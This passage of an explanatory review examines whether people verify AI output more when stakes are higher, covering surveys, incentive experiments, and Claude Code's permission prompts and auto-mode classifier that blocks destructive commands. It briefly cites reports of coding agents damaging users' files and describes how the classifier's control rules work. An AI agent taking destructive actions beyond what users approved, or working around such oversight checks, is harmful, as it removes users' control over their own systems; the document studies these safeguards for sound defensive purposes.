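The three groups differed, but a range from 1.4% to 38% is too wide to give much confidence in any of the figures. People probably find it easier to write "I always check" in a text box than to claim that they always take a particular step.

What counts as a check also varies. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) found that 93% to 100% of the students who used AI for a given assignment named at least one way they had verified its output. They named manual reasoning most consistently, at 71% to 82% depending on the assignment. That could mean reworking the problem or reading the answer and finding that it made sense, and the two methods probably catch errors at very different rates.

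Stakes are one of several reasons people give for checking. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of respondents selected an important or high-stakes subject as a reason to double-check. More selected making sure that their own information was accurate (58.5%) or that it was accurate before they shared it (52.2%). Checking before sharing is partly about stakes too, since it concerns harm to other people, so 38.9% may underestimate how many people check because of stakes. When asked how important it was to know that a chatbot wasn't confident, 79% considered it important for health advice, 59% for everyday information such as recipes, and 42% for role-play and games. People evidently distinguish between serious and trivial topics, but wanting a warning isn't evidence that they look things up.

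The written answers that Kelley and colleagues collected contain several personal rules. Some people check work that will go to a client or might embarrass them. Others don't check because they use AI only for entertainment, or because they use it to save time and checking would defeat the purpose. Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This rule depends on how likely an error appears to be, not on the stakes. The researchers point out that people who follow it will skip the check when errors are hard to spot.

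Experience of errors has a similar effect. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had trouble with unreliable, poorly supported or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. The survey didn't cover what would have happened if an answer had been wrong.

When checking takes too long, people may stop using AI for the task. One person interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) gave up on finding research papers with AI because sorting out the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones. In all, 22 participants had dropped AI for particular tasks while still using it for others. Tiulkanov's flowchart would also steer someone without expertise away from AI, but these participants made their decision by considering the effort of checking,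 which the flowchart leaves out.

### What prompts workers to think critically

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least weekly (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). Participants described 936 real tasks and reported thinking critically during 555 of them, or 59%.

Critical thinking in this study includes more than verification. It also covers setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and adjusting the tone of a text, though many of the examples were checks. In written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing an output with outside sources, and 23 described looking at the sources the AI cited. The researchers first showed everyone examples of critical thinking, which made the question clearer but may also have led people to report more critical thinking.

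Fear of a bad outcome was the most common motive, mentioned by 116 participants. One was a pharmacist who double-checked documents for a professional review because an error could have led to suspension. Another 55 participants said that a task was too trivial to need critical thought. So far, people seem to have decided when to think critically based on the stakes.

Eighty-three participants gave trust in the AI as a reason for not thinking critically, 58 said its answers were hard to inspect, for instance because they didn't know the subject, and 44 said they had too little time. A sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, so had little time to think about the results. The representative was also responding to stakes, but feared the consequences of being slow. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left verification to others on the team, which is sensible if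 they actually do it.

Lee and colleagues also modelled which tasks involved critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds that a participant reported thinking critically, while the odds were about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to evaluate the output. These are correlations, but they suggest a problem for the contract clause, because someone who doesn't know how to evaluate a legal answer may be less likely to examine it, even when the stakes are high.

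Many people in the survey gave stakes as a reason for thinking critically. But the model didn't include the stakes of each task, so the survey can't show whether the same person thinks harder about a serious task than about a trivial one.

Lee and colleagues also object to triage itself, arguing that people who think critically only when the stakes are high get too little practice, so their judgement may have deteriorated by the time they need it. The idea comes from Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", which describes how operators lose skills when machines take over the routine work and leave them the exceptions. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't test this. If the argument is right, individuals have a reason to check a few unimportant outputs occasionally, much as a firm would sample outputs from a tier that nobody routinely checks.

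### What researchers observed

People's actual behaviour is harder to study, because most checking leaves no record that researchers can get. AI companies, however, have their users' conversations. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used Claude models to classify 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 by whether they contained certain behaviours, such as checking a fact. In 1,209 of them (12.3%), Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

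When Claude produced artifacts such as code or documents, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than when it gave ordinary answers, 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. This is somewhat surprising, because people often run the code or pass the document on to someone else. But they were also 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result over several exchanges, so they weren't putting in less effort overall.

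Anthropic offers three explanations for the lower figures. Users may accept polished work because it looks finished, or they may be making things for which factual accuracy matters less, such as the layout of an app. They may also be checking outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, in which case they wouldn't be checking less. This third possibility seriously limits what the data can show, because for some artifacts an outside test is the best check. Running a program on a few examples, for instance, is much better than asking Claude whether it works. The index also doesn't measure stakes, so its figures don't separate low-stakes work, such as a birthday card, from high-stakes work, such as a legal document.

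Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran their own experiment for *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, so they could observe more of the process. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them a chatbot with planted errors, which it was told to defend if challenged. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article (11 errors), and planned a trip to Copenhagen (20 errors). They could also use a search engine. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting.

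For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final answer. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot. They then looked for patterns in the recordings that were associated with high or low overreliance.

While planning the trip, people in the high group typically copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing it. Those in the low group pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text afterwards. In the summary and trip tasks, people who kept fewer errors tended to spend time reading the task before using the chatbot.

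In the ranking task, nine participants with high overreliance paused for a long time and then wrote follow-up questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They had noticed that something might be wrong, but they asked the same system that had made the mistake, and its answers persuaded them. If a survey had asked these participants whether they checked the output, they could truthfully have said yes.

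Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this behaviour may have been a response to the 15-minute limit, which they set so that participants would need the chatbot's help. A chatbot that always defends its errors is also harder to correct than one that sometimes backs down. The researchers describe their tasks as low-risk. The worst outcome was a poor answer in an experiment, so people might well have been more careful with a real trip they were paying for.

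### Whether people check more when more is at stake

The evidence on users differs both in how researchers learned about checking and in what they learned about stakes.

| Source | How researchers learned about checking | Information about stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Self-report, 1,000 users | High stakes as one possible reason to check |
| Kelley and colleagues | Self-report, 890 written answers | Only when people brought it up |
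| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | Self-report | Perceived risk and importance, as explanations for checking |
| Lee and colleagues | Self-report, 936 tasks | Only when people brought it up |
| *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* | Self-report, by assignment | None |
| Oyemike and colleagues | Self-report, 411 users | None |
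| Anthropic | Observation, 9,830 conversations | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Observation, 77 participants | None; every task was low-risk |

All the evidence about stakes is self-reported. Neither study that observed behaviour compared serious tasks with trivial ones. Many users believe they check more when more is at stake, and they may be right, but these sources can't confirm it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found the same gap when they reviewed research on how people detect AI errors. They focus on chatbots that answer on behalf of an organisation, such as a company's customer service assistant or a hospital's medical assistant. People usually use such a chatbot to get something done, not to judge its accuracy, and the organisation's name may make the answer look already vetted.

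The review separates three things that a single question about trust would mix up: recognising that an answer may be wrong (scepticism), checking it against another source (verification), and letting it affect a decision (reliance). Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish attempting to verify an answer from succeeding. All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When people in the other studies relied less on a wrong answer, the researchers often had to make assumptions about whether those people had doubted or checked it.

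Blanchard and colleagues expected that people might examine an answer more closely if they knew its subject was error-prone or high-stakes, but none of the studies they reviewed varied the subject. A study that uses only medical questions can't show that people are more careful about medicine than about other subjects.

In one trial covered by the review, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tended to fail worked better, helping people find errors in three kinds of task. Someone checking a contract would probably benefit more from knowing that the assistant often gets notice periods wrong than from a reminder that contracts are important, because they would know where to look.

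In an experiment, Warren and colleagues had 5,151 people each judge a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People were more sceptical about the medical answers, but the researchers recorded only what people thought of the answer, not whether they would have looked it up.

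## Experiments that raised the stakes for people using AI advice

Experiments can test whether people check more when an error would matter more, which the surveys couldn't do. Researchers give people a task and an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong. They offer some participants more money for right answers, or tell them a mistake would be more serious, and count how often people accept wrong advice.

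Higher stakes might lead people to put in more effort, by spending longer on a decision or looking for other information. They might also make people better at accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Triage by stakes needs both, but in some experiments people put in more effort without judging the advice more accurately.

### Larger rewards for solving mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people decide whether to check AI advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. For example, people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss. If they are right, people should accept fewer wrong answers when a right answer is worth more or when checking is easier.

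In the experiment on rewards, 114 people looked for the exits of difficult mazes using suggestions from a simulated AI. Each person did one block of mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and another for 50 cents, in random order. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, while the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when a maze was worth 50 cents instead of 1 cent, but highlighting the route, which made the answer easier to check, had a larger effect. On the scale of the researchers' statistical models, the larger reward reduced overreliance by 0.93 and the highlighting reduced it by 2.47. In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighting also marked every place where the AI's route went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

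Mazes are unusually easy to check because anyone patient enough can trace the route and be certain whether it works, which the office worker can't do with a contract clause. Vasconcelos and colleagues also used perfect explanations, which real AI systems don't provide. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to put in effort. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to decisions with serious consequences, partly because people weigh losses and gains differently.

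### More time without better decisions

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, also expected higher stakes to reduce overreliance, but found the opposite. Participants looked at "X-rays" of imaginary creatures called Blockies, each made of eight blocks, and decided whether each creature was healthy or had an invented bone disease. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants judged 40 images alone and later judged them again with recommendations from an AI, which was right about 28 and wrong about 12.

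In the low-stakes group, participants read that the disease was mild and its treatment low-risk. They were promised a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappear at 60%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and saw an on-screen warning. They were promised £4.50, which would shrink below 90% accuracy and disappear at 75%, but Johnson ultimately paid everyone in both groups £4.50.

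Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed data from 52, 28 with raised stakes and 24 with low stakes. When they had AI recommendations, the raised-stakes group took longer over each image than the low-stakes group, but they were no more accurate overall and accepted more of the wrong recommendations.

This is odd because someone who accepted every recommendation would be right only 70% of the time. If the bonus shrank in proportion, that person would keep about £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the raised-stakes group. Participants could have noticed the AI's error rate because they had practised on 20 images with the correct diagnoses shown, and the AI misdiagnosed 6 of them.

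Johnson also examined cases where someone first made the right diagnosis and the AI then recommended the wrong one. In the low-stakes group, people were more likely to keep their right answer when they took longer, with each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripling the odds. This advantage disappeared in the raised-stakes group.

The abstract goes further and says that participants increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took more time. The estimates don't support that for the raised-stakes group. The odds ratio is 3.09 for time and 0.32 for the interaction between time and stakes. Multiplying them gives 0.99, so in that group extra time was hardly associated with deferring to wrong advice. Participants also chose how long to take, and probably spent longer on images they found difficult, so the data can't show what would happen if an employer told people to slow down.

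The main weakness is the small sample: 52 people, who each saw only 12 wrong recommendations. When people's first answer was right, the median participant kept it 33% of the time with raised stakes and 42% with low stakes, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Johnson also changed the bonus, the accuracy it required, the description of the disease and the warning all at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The raised-stakes group may not even have felt that more was at stake, since the median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups.

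Johnson suggests that people couldn't judge their own answers because the images were too complicated, and that pressure then made them defer to the AI. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Two versions of one paper

In a different paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) studied the threat of losing pay. The first version was subtitled "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making", but in the second version they no longer found a consistent benefit.

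In both versions, participants read a hotel review and judged whether it was genuine or written to deceive. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. Two measures describe how they used the advice: how often people who started with a wrong answer switched when the AI was right, and how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong.

For the first experiment in the original version, Haduong and Smith recruited 161 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept data from 85. They told 40 of these workers that their pay would be fixed and the other 45 that errors would reduce a bonus. For eight of the reviews, each error would cost 80 cents of a possible $2 bonus, so three errors would use it up. For another eight, each error would cost 10 cents of a possible $1, so a worker who got all eight wrong would still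 keep 20 cents.

When an error cost 80 cents, people switched to the AI's right answers more often than people on fixed pay, and they kept their own right answers about as often. When an error cost 10 cents, they gave up right answers more often. Haduong and Smith concluded that high stakes made people use the advice more appropriately, but the effects they reported were around 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Final accuracy was 49% with the threatened bonus and 48% with fixed pay, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

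The second version had 302 participants from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. It added a time limit as another kind of pressure and tested two kinds of explanation. One, called LIME, highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's prediction, and the other was a written explanation by a generative model. The threat of losing pay had these effects:

| Explanation | Switching when the AI was right | Keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong |
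|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Worse |
| Highlighted words | Better | No change |
| Written explanation | Worse | Worse |

These effects were small. People facing the threat took 40% longer to make their first judgement and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. In Johnson's experiment, too, extra effort brought little benefit.

The change in conclusion between the two versions is smaller than it looks. The effects were tiny in the first version and minor in the second, and their direction depended on the size of the penalty or the kind of explanation. Several people in the second version admitted to guessing because they couldn't find anything that separated genuine reviews from deceptive ones. Putting a bonus at risk can make people look for longer, but that doesn't help if they don't know what to look for. The second version is stronger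 evidence because it has more participants, but it mainly shows that pay had little effect on a task people couldn't do.

### When people can say "I don't know"

Participants in these experiments had to give an answer, whereas a worker who is unsure about a contract can leave the question open until a lawyer is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) always let participants decline to answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total and asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

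The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Stronger models often answered most of them correctly. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to unreliable AI advice, not how reliable AI is.

With no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in another. People who could ask the AI declined only 6% and 3%.

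The researchers then added stakes by paying participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one and giving nothing for "I don't know". Study 3 had 843 participants, and those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The table shows the results for the average question, counting every answer that was neither right nor "I don't know" as wrong.

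| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, stakes | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, no stakes | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI available, stakes | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Stakes did help the people who had AI. With money at stake, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their wrong answers fell by 11 percentage points. About half of that drop came from more right answers and half from more "I don't know" answers. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people with neither AI nor money at stake. By the payment rule, people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents.

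The other two experiments with stakes gave similar results for accuracy. In Study 2, 812 participants read the payment rule only once. Among those with AI, stakes raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% but hardly changed how often people declined to answer. In Study 4, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Stakes raised right answers from 7% to 14% and "I don't know" responses from 1% to 7%. The researchers had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining to answer, but none of the three experiments clearly showed this. The larger problem was that people with AI almost never declined to answer when there were no stakes.

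The confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest why stakes didn't have a larger effect. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, and declining costs nothing, it makes sense to answer whenever you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. This is Chow's rule applied to a person instead of a classifier. Participants who had AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, although they were right only 17% of the time. If those ratings roughly reflect how likely they thought they were to be right, they would have expected to gain money by answering.

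Raising both the reward and the penalty to $10 wouldn't change that calculation. It would help only if the larger sums made people doubt the advice or look for other evidence. Making the penalty larger than the reward would change the calculation, because people would need more confidence to answer. For example, if a wrong answer cost nine times what a right one earned, they should answer only when they were more than 90% sure.

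Marcoccia and colleagues describe their incentives as modest, and nobody could win or lose more than 60 cents. They also didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so the extra right answers could have come from checking or from trusting their own memory. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments don't show how people would treat an assistant that is usually right, which is what most users have.

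### Incentives combined with feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found the clearest improvement in how people used AI advice, but they tested money and feedback together. Participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt people towards an intuitive wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

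In Study 3, a group of 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. Another 212 people got neither incentives nor feedback. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
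| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct without access to the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they weren't just more suspicious of all advice. Triage needs this kind of improvement, but they still followed about 58% of the wrong advice.

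The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Incentives and feedback improved people's answers by 22 percentage points without a chatbot, but by only 15 points with a chatbot that was wrong. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people thinking harder about the puzzles rather than examining the chatbot's answers. The gap between working alone and working with a wrong chatbot grew from about 12 points to 19.

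The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Someone who follows the chatbot and immediately sees that the answer was wrong learns something about the chatbot, even if no money is involved. A worker who sends an email about a contract may not learn about an error until a dispute starts, if ever. Promising that worker a bonus for accuracy might have a much smaller effect than this experiment suggests.

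### Whether to use an algorithm at all

People can also respond to high stakes by refusing to use AI. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when people know the algorithm performs better than the alternative. People make this decision before they see any output, so it differs from deciding whether to accept or check a particular answer.

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or a human expert should provide its service. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Students received €4 if the service succeeded, so the algorithm was always the better bet. Each student saw one of six services. Three had potentially serious consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case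 files), and three had milder ones (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather).

In the serious cases, 49.3% of people avoided the algorithm, compared with 29.2% in the milder ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would think more carefully about the serious cases and so choose the algorithm more often. Filiz and colleagues call this result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people avoided the better option most often where a failure would do the most harm. But with these success rates, the extra avoidance lowered the average chance of success by only about 2 percentage points.

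The six services differ in much more than how serious a failure would be. For example, people are used to computers forecasting the weather, and they may dislike self-driving cars for reasons unrelated to the stakes. The students' ratings also didn't clearly separate the services. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated choosing recipes at 7.9, not far below assessing criminal cases at 8.7. Participants might also have worried about how the algorithm would fail, since they couldn't tell from a success rate whether the failures would be minor mistakes or fatal crashes.

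Critics at two conferences and a reviewer for the journal objected that the scenarios could trigger too many other associations. In the working paper *When it really matters*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) call this criticism "certainly justified" and describe a new experiment that varied only the severity of the consequences. They later published it in a journal as *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (2026).

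This time, 150 students chose between a management consultant and a computer program to advise a company on a complex decision. The success rates were again 60% and 70%. Half the students read that the decision would make very little difference to the company, and the other half read that a failure could threaten its existence. Students in both groups earned €1 for a success.

When the consequences were minor, 17.3% of participants avoided the program, compared with 30.7% when they were serious (p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The difference was much larger among the 99 business students, at 11.5% against 36.2% (p = 0.008). The researchers suggest that these students were more familiar with such decisions.

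In the published figures, the other 51 students showed the opposite pattern. Seven of the 23 who read about minor consequences avoided the program (30%), compared with 6 of the 28 who read about serious ones (21%). These groups are very small, but their results are a reason not to put much weight on the result for business students. The new experiment makes it more likely that severity itself leads some people to avoid algorithms, but it doesn't settle the question.

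Avoiding AI when the stakes are high can be reasonable, and Tiulkanov's flowchart leads people to that choice if they can't check the output. It is a mistake when the alternative is worse. Both experiments were designed so that the human experts performed worse than the algorithm. Participants also couldn't use the algorithm and then have an expert check its output, which is often the most sensible choice for a serious decision.

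The avoidance that Filiz and colleagues found is compatible with the greater acceptance of wrong advice in Johnson's experiment. Both could come from people trying to avoid blame instead of trying to find the right answer, though neither experiment measured this. A manager might reject an AI system because choosing it would be hard to defend if something went wrong, while an employee who already has the AI's recommendation on the screen might follow it because ignoring it would be harder to defend.

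### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that higher stakes help when people are able to check the answer. The experiments roughly fit this pattern.

| Experiment | How well people could judge the answer | What was at stake | Wrong advice accepted when stakes rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | They could trace the route | 50 cents instead of 1 cent per maze | Less |
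| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 42% to 64% correct without AI | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, with feedback | Less |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | 27% to 28% correct without AI | 10 cents won or lost per answer | Probably less: fewer requests for advice and fewer wrong answers |
| Haduong and Smith, second version | Close to guessing | Part of a bonus lost per error | Slightly more, or no change |
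| Johnson | The images were complicated and the symptoms unfamiliar | Up to £4.50 instead of £1.50 for the whole task | More |

In the earlier arithmetic, raising L makes a check more worthwhile, but the check prevents losses only if q, the catch rate, is well above zero. More effort raised the catch rate in the mazes. It probably didn't in the hotel reviews, so people spent more time and were no better off. That explains why higher stakes might not help, but not why they would make people perform worse, as Johnson found. People could have deferred to the AI under pressure, or the result could be due to chance, given the sample size.

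The pattern is only suggestive, because five experiments that differ in so many ways could fit it by chance. The film questions also don't fit it perfectly, since higher stakes improved people's accuracy even though they knew few of the answers. They may have benefited from ignoring an adviser that was almost always wrong, even without a good way to check its advice.

The experiments also differed in feedback. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people could find out when they had been wrong to trust the chatbot, and adjust. Haduong and Smith gave no feedback in their first version, to keep participants' trust in the AI from changing, so those participants could have followed bad advice throughout without discovering it.

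In Haduong and Smith's second version, limiting people to 30 seconds per review hurt their performance much more than the threat of losing pay did. People rushed, finishing in about 20 seconds on average, and both their accuracy and their use of the advice got worse. One participant explained, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

In Study 2 of Shaw and Nave, which had 485 participants, a 30-second time limit reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% on questions where the chatbot was available. But people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). A deadline may therefore harm people's own reasoning without making them trust the chatbot more. It could also cancel any benefit from the higher stakes that often come with it.

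The size of the reward explains little about how well people used advice. They used it better for 20 cents per answer in one experiment and worse for a £4.50 bonus in another. Whether people can see what each decision is worth may matter more. Vasconcelos and colleagues set a reward for each maze and let every participant experience both reward levels. Johnson's participants saw only one bonus scheme, and their payment depended on their accuracy over the whole task, so they could not easily see how much a single diagnosis mattered.

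### Why a bonus may not stand for a real loss

All of these experiments used small sums of money or imaginary consequences. Losing part of a bonus leaves people no worse off than before they took part. A pharmacist who could be suspended for an error, like the one in Lee and colleagues' survey, has much more to lose and might check far more carefully.

In the experiments, the person who made the decision also received the money, but at work the loss often falls on someone else, so real stakes aren't just larger bonuses. A doctor may care about a patient far more than any participant cared about a hotel review, but an indifferent employee may have less personal reason to check than a participant who could lose 80 cents.

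Real consequences also bring accountability, and the evidence on how it affects reliance on AI and other automation is mixed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people relied less uncritically on automation when they were accountable for accuracy. But in the first version of their paper, Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues in which responsibility led people to rely on AI less appropriately. The difference could depend on whether people expect to be blamed for being wrong, which gives them a reason to check the AI, or for not following the system, which gives them a reason to accept its answer.

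High-stakes work can also leave less time for checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual predictions and instead asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This is reasonable when time is short, but it means trusting the system as a whole instead of checking each output.

The error rates in the experiments are unrealistically high too. The AI was wrong 30% of the time in Johnson's experiment, half the time in Haduong and Smith's first version and almost always in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. Someone who has used an assistant for a year and seen one error in 50 answers has much less reason to be suspicious. If people check less when errors are rare, as Naito argues, high stakes would have to make them check despite a long record of right answers, and no experiment in this section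 tested whether that happens.

Researchers can't ethically put patients or companies at risk to see whether people check AI outputs more carefully when the stakes are higher. But an employer could get closer to the answer by planting errors in both routine and important outputs, comparing how many its reviewers catch in each, and then removing any they missed.

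## Permission prompts in a coding agent: Claude Code

Anthropic has paid for an experiment of this kind with its coding agent, Claude Code, although all the planted errors were serious. A coding agent is an AI program that carries out requests in ordinary language, such as "fix the login page", by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. A wrong command can do damage as soon as it runs, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which does nothing until somebody acts on it.

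As Anthropic explained in 2025, Claude Code originally needed the user's approval to change anything or run most commands, though it could read files freely. The user saw the proposed command and could approve it, refuse it, or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that sort. This was close to a uniform rule, and a developer could face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

Whether such prompts are worthwhile depends mostly on what share of dangerous commands the developer catches. Suppose that answering a prompt takes ten seconds, which costs about 17 cents if a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, and that one command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage. A developer who caught every dangerous command would prevent an average of 50 cents of damage per prompt. If they caught fewer than a third of them, the prompts would cost more than they saved.

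### Prompts and plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who are constantly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they approve. It resembles automation bias, but the number of requests is a large part of the cause.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If 97 in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. But the rate looks more suspicious given that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code writes in plan mode, where it investigates a task and describes what it intends to do before editing anything.

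A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole task in prose, which users can compare with what they wanted. A command appears in the middle of the work, and its text may reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. In another 80, users had let the agent act without prompts.

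Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command. In Claude Code, the user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then explains what to change. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted.

Other evidence suggests that developers mainly watch for misunderstandings. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervened while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

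People seem to take a check seriously when they can compare the output with their own intentions, which is a reason to ask them fewer, broader questions. But this doesn't show that they would notice a danger in a plan, and even a sensible plan can lead to a destructive command that wasn't in it.

The prompts were meant to have users check nearly everything, but many users turned them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all prompts.

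A sandbox restricts the files and networks that a command can reach, which reduces prompts without relying on anyone's attention. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%. The sandbox lowers the loss L in the earlier arithmetic, so fewer actions need a check.

### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts by sorting actions according to their potential consequences. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as an optional preview at launch. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August and is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

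Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that only read | Opening a file, searching the code | They run | They can't change anything |
| Edits inside the project | Rewriting a source file | They run | People can review and undo them with version control |
| Everything else | Most shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | A classifier allows or blocks them | They could do lasting damage |

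Claude Code's classifier is a second AI model that Anthropic designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. By default, it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to a production system, and sending sensitive data to outside servers. It allows routine steps such as installing software packages that the project already lists.

The default rules also depend on who would bear the loss. Claude may delete the exact computing jobs it created earlier in a session, but the classifier blocks it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began. One rule in Anthropic's documentation covers a case much like the office worker's delete command. The classifier blocks Claude from deleting files from a shared scratch folder by age or name pattern, since some may belong to other people. Claude has to name the specific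 path instead.

Some rules deal with stakes that aren't visible in the command. If a command would force-delete a folder and the classifier can't tell which one, it blocks the command until the location is clear. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any. These checks are better than sorting commands by name, because the same command can be harmless in one project and destroy a day's work in another. They also spare the user most of the sorting.

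The user's approval matters as well as the stakes, since users sometimes want a dangerous action. They can approve one in conversation, but they have to be specific. For example, telling Claude that it may "force-push" (overwrite the history of a shared project) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch, or line of development, that Claude may overwrite.

The middle tier's weakness is that users can undo an edit only if somebody notices it was wrong. A mistake in a billing program is easy to reverse on the day Claude writes it, but not after the program has overcharged customers for a month. Auto mode therefore relies on someone reviewing the code later. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with it.

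### When Claude Code asks a person again

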